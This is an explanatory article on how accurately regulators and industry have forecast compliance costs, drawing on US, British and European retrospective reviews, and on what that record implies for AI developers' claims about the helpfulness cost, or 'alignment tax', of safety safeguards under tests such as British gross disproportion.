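# Overestimated compliance costs and AI developers' claims about what safety costs in helpfulness

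## What a safety cost claim is and why its accuracy matters

A safety cost claim is a statement of what must be given up to reduce a risk. Firms make such claims when a government proposes a safety rule, and regulators, trade associations and campaign groups respond with their own figures. In artificial intelligence, the claim is often more about usefulness than money. A developer argues that a safeguard would make its model worse at the work people want from it. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI model, such as safety training, a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, or restricted access. Governments weigh these costs when they decide what to require, so a wrong figure can lead to a wrong decision even when everyone agrees on the size of the risk.

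People argued over such figures long before AI. In 1998 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews US regulations, observed that industry representatives and think tanks thought the government's cost estimates were too low, while public interest groups and federal agencies thought they were too high. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) found in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that few people had compared the estimates with what the rules actually cost. Regulators had no general mandate to look back and little incentive to do so, since the answer might embarrass them. Existing studies have found forecasts of total cost too high more often than too low, with plenty of exceptions.

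### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Most cost claims come while legislators are drafting a bill or a regulator is taking public comments. At that point the developer holds most of the evidence, and the regulator mostly sees what the developer discloses. The developer can run its model with and without a filter, count the legitimate requests the filter blocks, price the extra computing and track whether customers leave. Its engineers also know which cheaper designs they have and haven't tried.

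California built SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones), around this imbalance. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes how the law leaves risk management to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, and has them disclose their evidence so that government bodies can check it.

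A developer's honest claim can also be badly wrong, because nobody knows in advance what engineers will invent once a rule obliges them to look for solutions. Harrington and colleagues attribute much of the overestimation they found to innovations that forecasters had not foreseen. A firm that opposes a rule also has a motive to exaggerate its cost, though a firm that expects the rule to hurt its rivals may have a motive to understate it.

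### The basic terms

An *ex ante estimate* is a forecast of what a rule or safeguard will cost, made before it is in place. The *ex post cost* is what it actually cost once in place. This figure is usually an estimate too, because the analyst has to subtract the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the rule or safeguard and can't be observed.

Suppose a rule requires a developer to run a filter with a *unit cost* of a tenth of a penny per request. Over ten billion requests a year, the *total cost* is £10m. If the developer would have spent £6m a year on a weaker filter anyway, to avoid bad publicity, the rule has added only £4m, and a claim of £10m uses the wrong baseline. If only five billion requests arrive, the total cost halves but the unit cost stays the same. Errors in quantity tend to affect estimates of benefits as well as costs, since a filter that screens fewer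 requests probably prevents less harm. Harrington and colleagues found that overestimates of total cost often arose because rules cut emissions by less than forecast, and they inferred that the forecasts of benefits may have been too high as well.

Analysts also have to choose which costs to include. Harrington and colleagues counted only direct compliance costs and left out indirect effects such as discouraged investment and slower innovation, largely because nobody had figures for individual rules. Those effects may be large, because in the economy-wide models the researchers cite, the long-run social costs of regulation are 30 to 50 per cent higher than what firms spend on compliance.

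The same choice comes up with AI, where a safeguard can impose costs that never appear in the developer's accounts. The *helpfulness cost* of a safeguard is the usefulness that legitimate users lose because of it, as when a model refuses a chemistry student's question or gives a programmer a vaguer answer. The *alignment tax*, which some papers call a "safety tax", is broader. It is the total extra cost of an aligned or safeguarded model over the best alternative without the measure, including staff time, computing and delay as well as lost usefulness. A safeguard can be high in one of these costs and low in another. A crude filter may cost almost nothing to build but block many harmless requests, while a careful training method may take months of work and leave users no worse off.

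### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The idea is older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that building an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) takes extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always take the fastest route. He estimated that a careful project would need at least 50 per cent more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever was less. He based this mainly on analogies with other demanding engineering, such as space probes and secure operating systems, so the figure is a judgement about projects nobody had yet attempted, not a measurement of AI models.

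Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, which appeared the next year as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano imagined having to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is more competent. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". It can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the point where alignment destroys all of the system's value.

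Researchers who trained language models then used the term to mean the performance a model loses through alignment training, which they could measure. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in a 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions that Wiktionary quotes, wanted a method without such a tax because a tax gives people a reason to use more capable, unaligned models. Yudkowsky was writing about development time, while Ouyang and colleagues were writing about performance, so two people who disagree about the size of "the alignment tax" may be measuring different things.

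### Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

A test in British safety law shows where a cost figure enters a decision. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires duty holders, the firms legally responsible for controlling a risk, to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". The standard reading of those words comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision on the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by a legal advice charity, an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against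 the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner succeeds only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the duty holder must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth in money terms. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. For cases in between,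 specialists often use a *disproportion factor*, which is how many times greater the cost must be than the value of the risk removed before the firm may omit the measure. HSE reports rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They set a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

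The test is well established in British practice, but its numerical form is a convention, and none of these factors has the force of law. HSE offers no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, and it knows of no authoritative guidance from the courts on which considerations count. It is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001. SHP Online, a trade publication for safety professionals, has pointed out that HSE relies on Edwards when enforcing criminal law, although the case was a personal injury claim that predates the 1974 Act.

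### A worked example

Take a safeguard that removes risk valued at £20m a year, and a disproportion factor of 3. Write *B* for the value of the risk removed, *F* for the factor and *C* for the yearly cost. The duty holder may omit the safeguard only if

*C* > *F* × *B* = 3 × £20m = £60m.

If the true cost is £50m, it is two and a half times the benefit, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard. Under the gross disproportion test, the developer must still adopt it, because £50m is below £60m. But if the developer states the cost as £100m and the regulator believes it, the claimed cost is five times the benefit, and the developer may leave the safeguard out. The public then continues to bear £20m of risk a year.

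Overstating a cost does not always change the result. A developer that doubles its figure wrongly avoids the safeguard only if the true cost is above £30m and no higher than £60m. If the true cost is £30m or less, the doubled figure does not exceed the £60m threshold, and if it is above £60m, the developer may omit the safeguard anyway. Understating a cost also does harm. If the true cost were £100m and somebody persuaded the regulator that it was £50m, the developer would have to adopt a safeguard that it could otherwise omit under the test.

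### Whether lost usefulness counts as a cost

Applying the test to claims about helpfulness assumes that the usefulness users lose counts as part of the sacrifice, along with the developer's own expenses. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, and there are good grounds to dispute it. Asquith's "money, time or trouble" most naturally means the owner's own. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on hazardous installations, defines the sacrifice as what the firm needs to implement the measure, less any savings the firm makes. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise counts the people, equipment and money that go into a measure, which do not include what a user loses when a chemistry question is refused.

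One reason to count lost benefits as a cost of safety is that regulators could otherwise require a safeguard that was cheap to install even if it ruined a valuable tool. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the British principle to complex models in engineering, includes a model's later benefits on the ground that too much caution can hold back advances that would help society.

The answer can decide whether a safeguard is compulsory. If £10m of the £100m claim above were engineering and computing and the other £90m were lost usefulness, the narrow reading would count only the £10m, and the safeguard would be compulsory however inflated the £90m was. But counting usefulness risks double counting. When users leave because a model has become less helpful, the developer's lost revenue partly measures the same loss the users have suffered.

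### Whether the test binds frontier AI developers

No law in force appears to apply this test to a developer's choice of safeguards for a frontier model. British workplace law comes closest. HSE considers that existing duties cover AI at work, and that those who use it must reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. In a 2018 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government stated that section 6 of the 1974 Act, which covers people who design or supply articles for use at work, applies to AI and machine learning software. On that view, a developer that sells a model to employers could be a duty holder. But a minister's answer does not bind a court, and section 6 is about safety at work. Much of what worries people about frontier models, such as a model helping a stranger build a biological weapon, falls outside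 it.

Australia has a similar duty. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a business must adopt an available and suitable control unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. New South Wales amended its law in February 2026 to extend the duty expressly to a business's use of AI and other "digital work systems". SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* listed most of the amendment as not yet in force that spring. In any case, the duty falls on the businesses that use such systems at work.

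The US Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no substantive standard in California that a frontier model must meet before release. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it has no gross disproportion test for deciding when they have done enough.

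Developers' own policies mostly work differently as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts ALARP, a method recognised in established risk standards, with the two approaches common in frontier AI. These are capability thresholds, which trigger particular safeguards once a model can do certain things, and marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a baseline that each developer picks for itself. Neither approach settles how much cost would excuse a developer from reducing risk further. Some developers' policies also provide for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the safety cases researchers have sketched for frontier AI mostly justify a finished model at release. They want safety cases to rest on managing risk throughout a system's life, as in other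 safety-critical industries, which includes identifying hazards, controlling them and defining an acceptable level of risk.

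## How predicted compliance costs have compared with realised costs

Since 1980, about a dozen reviews have compared predicted compliance costs with later estimates of what firms spent, mostly for environmental and workplace rules in the United States. Every review that counted errors in both directions found more overestimates than underestimates. The margin ranges from slight to overwhelming, and it depends heavily on who made the forecast and whether the reviewer compared total or unit costs.

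### The first reviews, and whose forecasts they used

The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made the earliest comparison in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It compared forecast and actual capital spending between 1974 and 1977 for five rules from the 1970s. Industry's forecasts were too high for four of the rules and EPA's for three, according to the EPA economist Simpson's working paper *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011). Harrington and colleagues report that EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 per cent below reported spending to 156 per cent above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. They also warn that the consultants used spending totals for whole sectors, which makes it hard to say how much any one rule cost.

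In 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed eight rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It concluded that the rules had cost considerably less than OSHA expected, and Simpson adds that two of them may even have saved firms money. Simpson slightly overstates the pattern by describing the forecast as too high in every case with figures. In Simpson's own data, OSHA forecast $24m for its rule on ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas used in hospitals, and the realised cost was $25m.

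In 1997, the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges reported in The American Prospect, a political magazine, that they had found twelve cases in which researchers had gone back to check a forecast of compliance costs. The forecast was too high in all twelve, and in eleven it was at least double the later figure.

Simpson describes Hodges's work as a study of industry's forecasts, and so finds the size of the errors unsurprising. But the magazine article includes forecasts from regulators and their consultants as well as from industry. OSHA's consultants made the forecasts for asbestos, coke ovens, cotton dust and vinyl chloride. EPA made those for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer) and for a later rule on coke ovens. Industry made the forecasts for benzene and for CFCs in car air conditioners. For sulphur dioxide, the article gives both an industry figure and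 an EPA one. These categories can overlap, because consultants may borrow industry's numbers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) left asbestos and vinyl chloride out of its review on the ground that those forecasts relied on industry estimates.

Some of the twelve cases also lack a realised cost. For CFCs, the article compares EPA's 1988 forecast with a 1993 estimate, made three years before the phase-out was due to finish. For EPA's coke oven rule, it compares a 1987 forecast of about $4bn with a 1991 forecast of $250m to $400m. For halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, it gives no cost figures and reports only that a committee doubted a phase-out was possible in 1989 and thought it feasible by 1993. Harrington and colleagues excluded comparisons between two forecasts because neither is a realised cost.

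Goodstein and Hodges limited their conclusion to rules that cut pollution at its source. They found that cost estimates for cleaning up existing pollution were too low. EPA estimated in 1972 that the country needed $12.6bn of sewage treatment systems, but spending by 1981 exceeded $160bn. Spending at sites in the Superfund programme, which cleans up toxic waste, overran by an average of 44 per cent.

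### Total costs and unit costs

Harrington and colleagues were stricter, accepting only forecasts by regulators and only rules that had a fairly detailed ex post estimate. They found 25 such rules through a literature search and conversations with more than 50 experts. Eighteen came from EPA and OSHA, four from California and three from other countries. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's own error range, or within 25 per cent of the forecast if the regulator had given a single number. They judged total cost, unit cost and the quantity of pollution removed separately.

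The estimate of total cost was too high for 12 rules, about right for five and too low for two, and the evidence did not settle the other six. The paper's abstract and conclusion put the number of underestimates at six, but its summary table and rule-by-rule appendix both give two. The two in the appendix are a pesticide ban and an OSHA rule on powered platforms, both of them small. Six is the number of rules whose *unit* cost was underestimated, so that figure was probably copied into the abstract by mistake.

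The version that Harrington and colleagues published in a journal in 2000 covers 28 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for three. The other 11 probably include some that the researchers could not classify, as in the earlier version. Simpson's summary of the paper lists 15 forecasts as too high, three as too low and 11 as accurate, which adds up to 29 rather than 28.

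The pattern for unit costs is quite different. In the 1999 paper, EPA's forecasts were too high for three rules and too low for four. OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two, so the two agencies together erred six times in each direction. The full sample still leans towards overestimates, by 12 to six, because the state and foreign regulators overestimated unit costs in six cases out of seven.

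The gap between total and unit costs comes mostly from rules that cut emissions by less than forecast, and the appendix shows that such savings can be misleading. It marks four of the 12 overestimates of total cost as cases in which compliance differed substantially from the plan. In three of those four, the regulator had underestimated the unit cost. OSHA's lead rule is one of them. Firms met it mainly with protective gear and hygiene measures instead of the engineering controls OSHA had priced, and years later the air in the plants still contained a lot of lead. Firms that do half the planned work can easily spend less than forecast even if each unit costs more than expected, but the public then gets less of the benefit the rule was meant to provide.

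Forecasts of total cost improved over time, but forecasts of unit cost did not. Total-cost forecasts were too high for all five federal rules from before 1981, when the White House tightened its oversight of rulemaking. For later federal rules, five were too high, two were too low and four were about right.

### Later reviews

The Office of Management and Budget compiled a larger set, 47 federal rules that five agencies issued between 1975 and 1996, and applied the same 25 per cent margin. Of the 40 rules whose costs it could compare, it judged 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate. According to a footnote, the small excess of overestimates is due entirely to the Department of Energy's efficiency standards for appliances, where four of six forecasts were too high and none was too low. Without those six standards, the sample has 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates.

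The two research teams sometimes classified the same rule in opposite ways. Harrington and colleagues counted OSHA's forecasts for coke ovens and lead as overestimates of total cost, because firms spent less than OSHA had predicted. The Office of Management and Budget counted both as underestimates, because the engineering controls that OSHA had priced turned out not to be feasible. Both readings are defensible, but the choice between them can change the count by several rules in a sample this small.

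Simpson also summarises European studies, which have even smaller samples. In a 2006 study for the UK government, MacLeod and colleagues found that cost forecasts for eight British rules were too high in five cases, too low in two and accurate in one. In the same year, Oosterhuis and colleagues examined five European Union environmental directives. Four forecasts were at least double the realised cost and the fifth was about right. They also reported on eight parts of a 1988 Dutch environmental plan. Five of those forecasts were too high, but only one by as much as a factor of two, and the combined forecast was 13 per cent above the realised total. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this small gap to good Dutch statistics.

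Anderson and Sherwood (2002) compared predicted and actual price changes for 17 EPA rules on fuels and vehicles, and found that most of the predictions were too high. The Stockholm Environment Institute (2002) examined the cost estimates industry gave when negotiating rules, and found them consistently higher than the realised costs.

The most sceptical of the recent reviews is *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021). They describe the earlier evidence of overestimation as largely suggestive, because the samples are small, overlap and rest partly on unpublished work. For instance, only five of the 18 EPA rules in the Office of Management and Budget's sample were economically significant, and price changes are an indirect measure of compliance cost. They used only peer-reviewed studies, 28 in all, covering 13 EPA rules. The direction of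 error in total cost could be judged for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were likely too high and one was about right. For unit cost, forecasts were likely too high for at least some firms under four rules, likely too low under two, and unclear under two more. They declined to draw any general conclusion about direction, but were more confident that EPA had misjudged how firms would comply, which happened with 10 of the 13 rules.

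Two newer projects did original research instead of recombining old cases, and Fraas and colleagues drew on both. In 2014 EPA published studies of five of its own rules. Resources for the Future, the institute where Harrington and colleagues worked, commissioned a wider set of studies, the Regulatory Performance Initiative, which reported in 2018. The initiative compared costs for eight federal regulations and found six forecasts too high, two too low and none within 25 per cent. Prices under all five appliance standards it studied were lower than the government had forecast, so one kind of rule again probably accounts for many of the overestimates.

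The table shows the counts for total cost, except where it states otherwise.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Cases compared | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 (capital spending) | EPA | 5 | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 (capital spending) | Industry | 5 | 4 | – | – | 1 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | OSHA | 8 | Nearly all with figures | 1 | – | – |
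| Goodstein and Hodges in The American Prospect, 1997 | Mixed | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | Regulators | 25 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 (unit cost) | Regulators | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators | 28 | 14 | – | 3 | 11 about right or unclear |
| Anderson and Sherwood, 2002 (prices) | EPA and industry | 17 | Most | – | – | – |
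| Stockholm Environment Institute, 2002 | Industry | – | Consistently | – | – | – |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | US federal agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 | – |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | UK regulators | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | EU directives | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Dutch plan of 1988, in the same study (no margin for accuracy) | Dutch government | 8 | 5 | – | 3 | – |
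| EPA, 2014 | EPA | 5 | – | – | – | No count of direction |
| Regulatory Performance Initiative, 2018 | US federal agencies | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | EPA | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 (unit cost) | EPA | 8 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 |

### Why an unbiased forecaster can be too high most of the time

Simpson argues that counts like these cannot show bias. In statistics, a forecast is unbiased if it equals the average of the possible outcomes. Reviewers instead count how often the forecast exceeds the outcome, which shows where the forecast lies relative to the median. If costs are skewed, with most rules fairly cheap and a few enormously expensive, the mean is higher than the median. A forecaster who always predicts the mean will then be too high on most rules and far too low on a few.

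He offers three reasons to expect skew. The first is that total cost is the product of two uncertain figures, the unit cost and the number of plants. Suppose each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Neither figure is skewed, but their product is, with a mean of 0.25 and a median of about 0.19. An unbiased forecast of 0.25 will therefore be too high roughly 60 per cent of the time.

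Economic models of production produce the same shape. Simpson considers an industry whose output depends on purchased inputs and on the emissions it is allowed. The cost of a small cut in emissions is then roughly the proportional cut multiplied by the profit that the emissions make possible. In a standard model (the Cobb-Douglas form), with emissions set to 1, that profit is

π = (1 − α) × *p*^(1/(1−α)) × (α/*w*)^(α/(1−α)),

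where *p* is the price of the product, *w* is the price of inputs and α measures how much output depends on those inputs. If α is 0.75, the product's price enters to the fourth power. A price 10 per cent higher than expected raises the cost by 46 per cent, while a price 10 per cent lower reduces it by only 34 per cent. Simpson let all three quantities vary symmetrically around their expected values, and 59 per cent of the resulting costs fell below the mean.

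His last reason is that engineers may invent cheap ways to comply with most rules but fail to do so for a few, and those few would pull the mean cost well above the typical cost.

If compliance costs were as skewed as the distributions in Simpson's examples, about six in ten forecasts would be too high. The Office of Management and Budget found a similar share, with 16 of the 28 inaccurate forecasts too high. The journal version of Harrington and colleagues found a much larger share, 14 out of 17. Stronger skew could also explain that result, but Simpson uses hypothetical distributions and does not measure how skewed compliance costs are.

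Average ratios also mislead because they can make unbiased forecasts look too high. Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and the regulator makes an unbiased forecast of 100. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, for an average of 1.33. A reviewer might report that forecasts were on average a third too high, but that excess comes entirely from dividing by the outcome. The ratio grows very fast as the realised cost approaches zero, so one rule that turned out almost free can dominate the average.

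Dividing realised cost by forecast avoids this. In the example, that ratio is 0.5 or 1.5, which averages exactly 1. The choice of ratio also matters for the 18 pairs of real forecasts and realised costs in Simpson's table. Forecast divided by realised cost averages about 1.9, which would suggest that regulators forecast nearly double the true cost, but realised cost divided by forecast averages about 1.1, which would suggest that they forecast slightly too low.

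### Simpson's regression

To test for bias without these problems, Simpson fitted a straight line to the 18 pairs:

realised cost = *a* + *b* × forecast + error.

If forecasts are unbiased, the intercept *a* should be 0 and the slope *b* should be 1. He found a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and an intercept close to zero, so he could not reject the hypothesis of no bias. Individual forecasts were still far off. The ratio of forecast to realised cost ranged from 0.207, where the rule cost nearly five times the forecast, to 11.2. He concludes that regulators' forecasts may suffer more from inaccuracy than from bias.

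Failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. With that standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with realised costs anywhere from a fifth below forecast to a tenth above it.

The make-up of Simpson's sample also matters. He needed both predicted and realised total costs, which few studies supply, so he could use only seven of the 28 rules in Harrington and colleagues and three of the eight British rules. Those three appear to be the two underestimates and the one accurate forecast. None of the five British overestimates entered the regression. The other eight entries are the parts of the Dutch plan, which are whole policy areas, such as climate change and waste management, and make up 87 per cent of the forecast costs in the sample.

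One entry largely determines the slope. The Dutch government's forecast for waste management was the biggest in the sample, at $4.8bn, and the realised cost was $5.4bn. Without that entry, the slope recalculated from Simpson's table drops to about 0.71, with a standard error of about 0.08, which is enough to reject the hypothesis of no bias. Leaving out one awkward case does not show that forecasts are biased, and Simpson also could not reject the hypothesis when he gave less weight to the costliest rules. But a result that depends on a single Dutch policy area is weak evidence that regulators get costs right on average. Simpson calls his findings "only suggestive" and the 18 pairs a convenience sample.

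### Which rules get checked

The dozen reviews agree partly because they cover some of the same rules, so they are not a dozen independent tests. The Office of Management and Budget's 47 rules include 15 of the 28 that Harrington and colleagues reviewed. Harrington and colleagues took six comparisons from the Office of Technology Assessment, and several of their rules, such as those on cotton dust and vinyl chloride, are also among the twelve that Goodstein and Hodges reviewed.

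The rules in these samples are also a small and unusual share of all rules. The Office of Management and Budget had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules since 1980, and it could not say why researchers had chosen to re-examine these 47. Eight of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' sample used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Regulators had overestimated unit costs for seven of the eight. Permit prices make realised costs easy to observe, and economists, who write most of these studies, tend to like market incentives. Harrington and colleagues worried that they had inadvertently selected rules especially prone to overestimation.

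Stories about particular rules may also be less well supported than people believe. Several of the experts whom Harrington and colleagues consulted believed that detailed evidence existed on a particular rule, but the researchers could not find it. Researchers are also more likely to study a forecast that was badly wrong than one that was roughly right. But Simpson suggests that regulators may have been most careful in analysing the rules that have good figures both before and after, in which case his sample would make forecasts look better than they usually are.

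Nobody can check the cost forecasts for rules that governments never issued, as Simpson also notes, and those forecasts probably include some of the worst overestimates. If regulators drop proposals that look too expensive, the rules that survive will include a disproportionate number with underestimated costs. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar effect in public works, where planners choose the components that look cheapest and so tend to choose the ones with the most optimistic estimates. Issued rules should therefore show a larger share of underestimates than the full set of proposals would, yet overestimates still outnumber them. The same problem will arise with AI safeguards, because if a regulator drops a safeguard over its claimed cost, nobody can test the claim.

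### Whether to correct every forecast downwards

In 1997 Carol Browner, then head of EPA, issued new limits on smog and soot. EPA estimated the cost at $6bn to $8bn a year, while a figure of $60bn from a member of the White House's economic staff circulated among opponents. Browner rejected even EPA's estimate as too high because she expected industry to find cheaper methods. Goodstein and Hodges, who recount this with approval, argue from the record that economists in government and universities, as well as lobbyists, overestimate the cost of cutting emissions by at least 30 per cent and generally by more than 100 per cent.

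Ackerman (2006), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs*, makes this case most confidently. He considers it clear that advance estimates of environmental costs are too high much more often than too low. He cites Hodges's twelve cases, the 14-to-3 split in Harrington and colleagues, and a Canadian study of chlorinated substances that reached the same conclusion. (He says eleven of Hodges's twelve cases were overestimates, but Goodstein and Hodges claim that all twelve were, and that eleven of the estimates were at least double the actual cost.) He accepts that some influences push estimates down, but thinks those that push them up are stronger and more numerous.

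Ackerman also responded to the Office of Management and Budget's finding that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules and underestimated it for only 14. Using a significance test, he calculated that if agencies had no bias, a random sample of 47 rules would look at least this lopsided 19 per cent of the time, so the finding could easily be due to chance.

The objection is fair, but it also weakens his own position. If cost errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as the same sample's 16 to 12 would occur more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 3 only about once in 80 samples. The 14-to-3 split is therefore better evidence, though the calculation assumes that the rules are independent and fairly chosen. It also tests only whether overestimates are more frequent than underestimates, which would be consistent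 with Simpson's argument.

Simpson concludes that it would be premature to revise regulators' cost estimates downwards as a matter of policy. He knows of nobody who has explicitly proposed doing so, though he thinks some commentators imply it. Robert Hahn, an economist who has written widely on regulatory analysis, has taken a similar view. Harrington and colleagues quote him arguing in 1996 that it is difficult to say how individual analyses are biased without evaluating each one in detail. By Simpson's account, Hahn and Paul Tetlock found in 2008 that the evidence on the direction of any bias was less clear-cut than the frequent allegations suggest. Hahn is also a party to the dispute, because Goodstein and Hodges cite as an extreme overestimate a 1990 report he co-wrote for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. The report predicted that amendments to the Clean Air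 Act would eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly through the closure of coke ovens. Almost seven years later, fewer than 7,000 workers had received the aid set aside for those who lost jobs to the amendments, and none of them came from a closed coke oven plant.

For regulators' own forecasts, the case against a general correction is stronger than the case for one. In the 1999 sample, EPA and OSHA underestimated unit costs as often as they overestimated them, so a uniform cut would have made about as many estimates worse as better. An agency that cut its cost estimates but not its benefit estimates would also make its rules look better than they are. The Office of Management and Budget found that benefits were overestimated for 19 rules and underestimated for only two, a much stronger bias than it found for costs. Corrections for particular kinds of rule have more support, since regulators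 overestimated the costs of seven of the eight market-based rules in Harrington and colleagues, and of appliance standards in two reviews.

### What the record supports for industry's claims

Industry has forecast compliance costs less accurately than regulators have. Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry overestimated costs more often than EPA did, and by larger margins. Anderson and Sherwood found that EPA's forecasts were closer than industry's to the actual change in prices. The Stockholm Environment Institute found consistent overestimates in the figures that companies put forward in negotiations. An AI developer would be in the same setting when telling a regulator how much a safeguard reduces helpfulness.

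Individual cases point the same way. The chemical industry predicted in the late 1970s that controlling benzene would cost $350,000 per plant, but then found a substitute that almost eliminated the cost, according to Goodstein and Hodges. Car makers forecast in 1993 that limits on CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, but a 1997 estimate put the cost at $40 to $400. Industry forecast that permits to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide would sell for $1,500, and EPA forecast $750, but by 1997 they sold for around $100. This last case is the most famous, but the permit price measures only the cost of removing one more ton. The total cost of the programme's first phase was almost exactly what EPA had forecast, at $779m against $764m in Simpson's table.

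So a regulator has good grounds to treat a company's forecast as more likely too high than too low, and to trust it less than an independent one. But there is no standard factor for correcting the forecast, because the reviews that isolate industry's forecasts are few and old, and the errors in the cases above range from less than double to more than tenfold. Most reviewers, including Harrington and colleagues, deliberately left out industry's figures. Ackerman complains that the Office of Management and Budget, by making a similar choice, excluded many of the most politically significant estimates.

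Nearly all of this evidence concerns direct spending on compliance, but the largest exaggerations may be in estimates of indirect costs. Ackerman examined a German industry federation's study of REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, when it was still a proposal. The study's estimate of the direct costs of registering and testing chemicals was only slightly higher than everyone else's. Its total was enormous because it put indirect costs, such as delayed innovation and lost productivity, at 650 times the direct costs. The highest ratio Ackerman knew of in any government, academic or campaign group study was about six. He had directed a rival study for the Nordic governments, and because the law had not yet taken effect, both sides had only forecasts to compare. The case is still a reason for caution about AI, where claims about lost helpfulness are also mostly about indirect effects.

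The Regulatory Performance Initiative's work on appliances is the closest the record comes to a test of lost usefulness. Its researchers used *Consumer Reports* ratings to check whether efficiency standards had made refrigerators, dishwashers and other machines perform worse. They found no loss of quality except in front-loading washing machines, and some aspects of performance had improved. However, the ratings came largely from laboratory tests, which can miss problems that appear only in home use.

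## Why cost estimates turn out too high or too low

Whether to doubt a particular cost forecast depends on what could have made it wrong. A forecaster who misses a cheaper technology overstates the cost of the protection itself. One who assumes every firm will comply may price the work correctly but still overstate total spending, because some firms never do it. Harrington and colleagues compiled a list of causes from their case studies and from conversations with regulators, but they could not show which cause matters most, because they had only 25 rules and several causes often affected the same rule.

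### Cheaper methods that nobody priced

Regulators often have to show that firms can meet a rule, so they base their cost estimates on equipment that already exists. Nobody can reliably predict inventions, and most forecasters leave them out.

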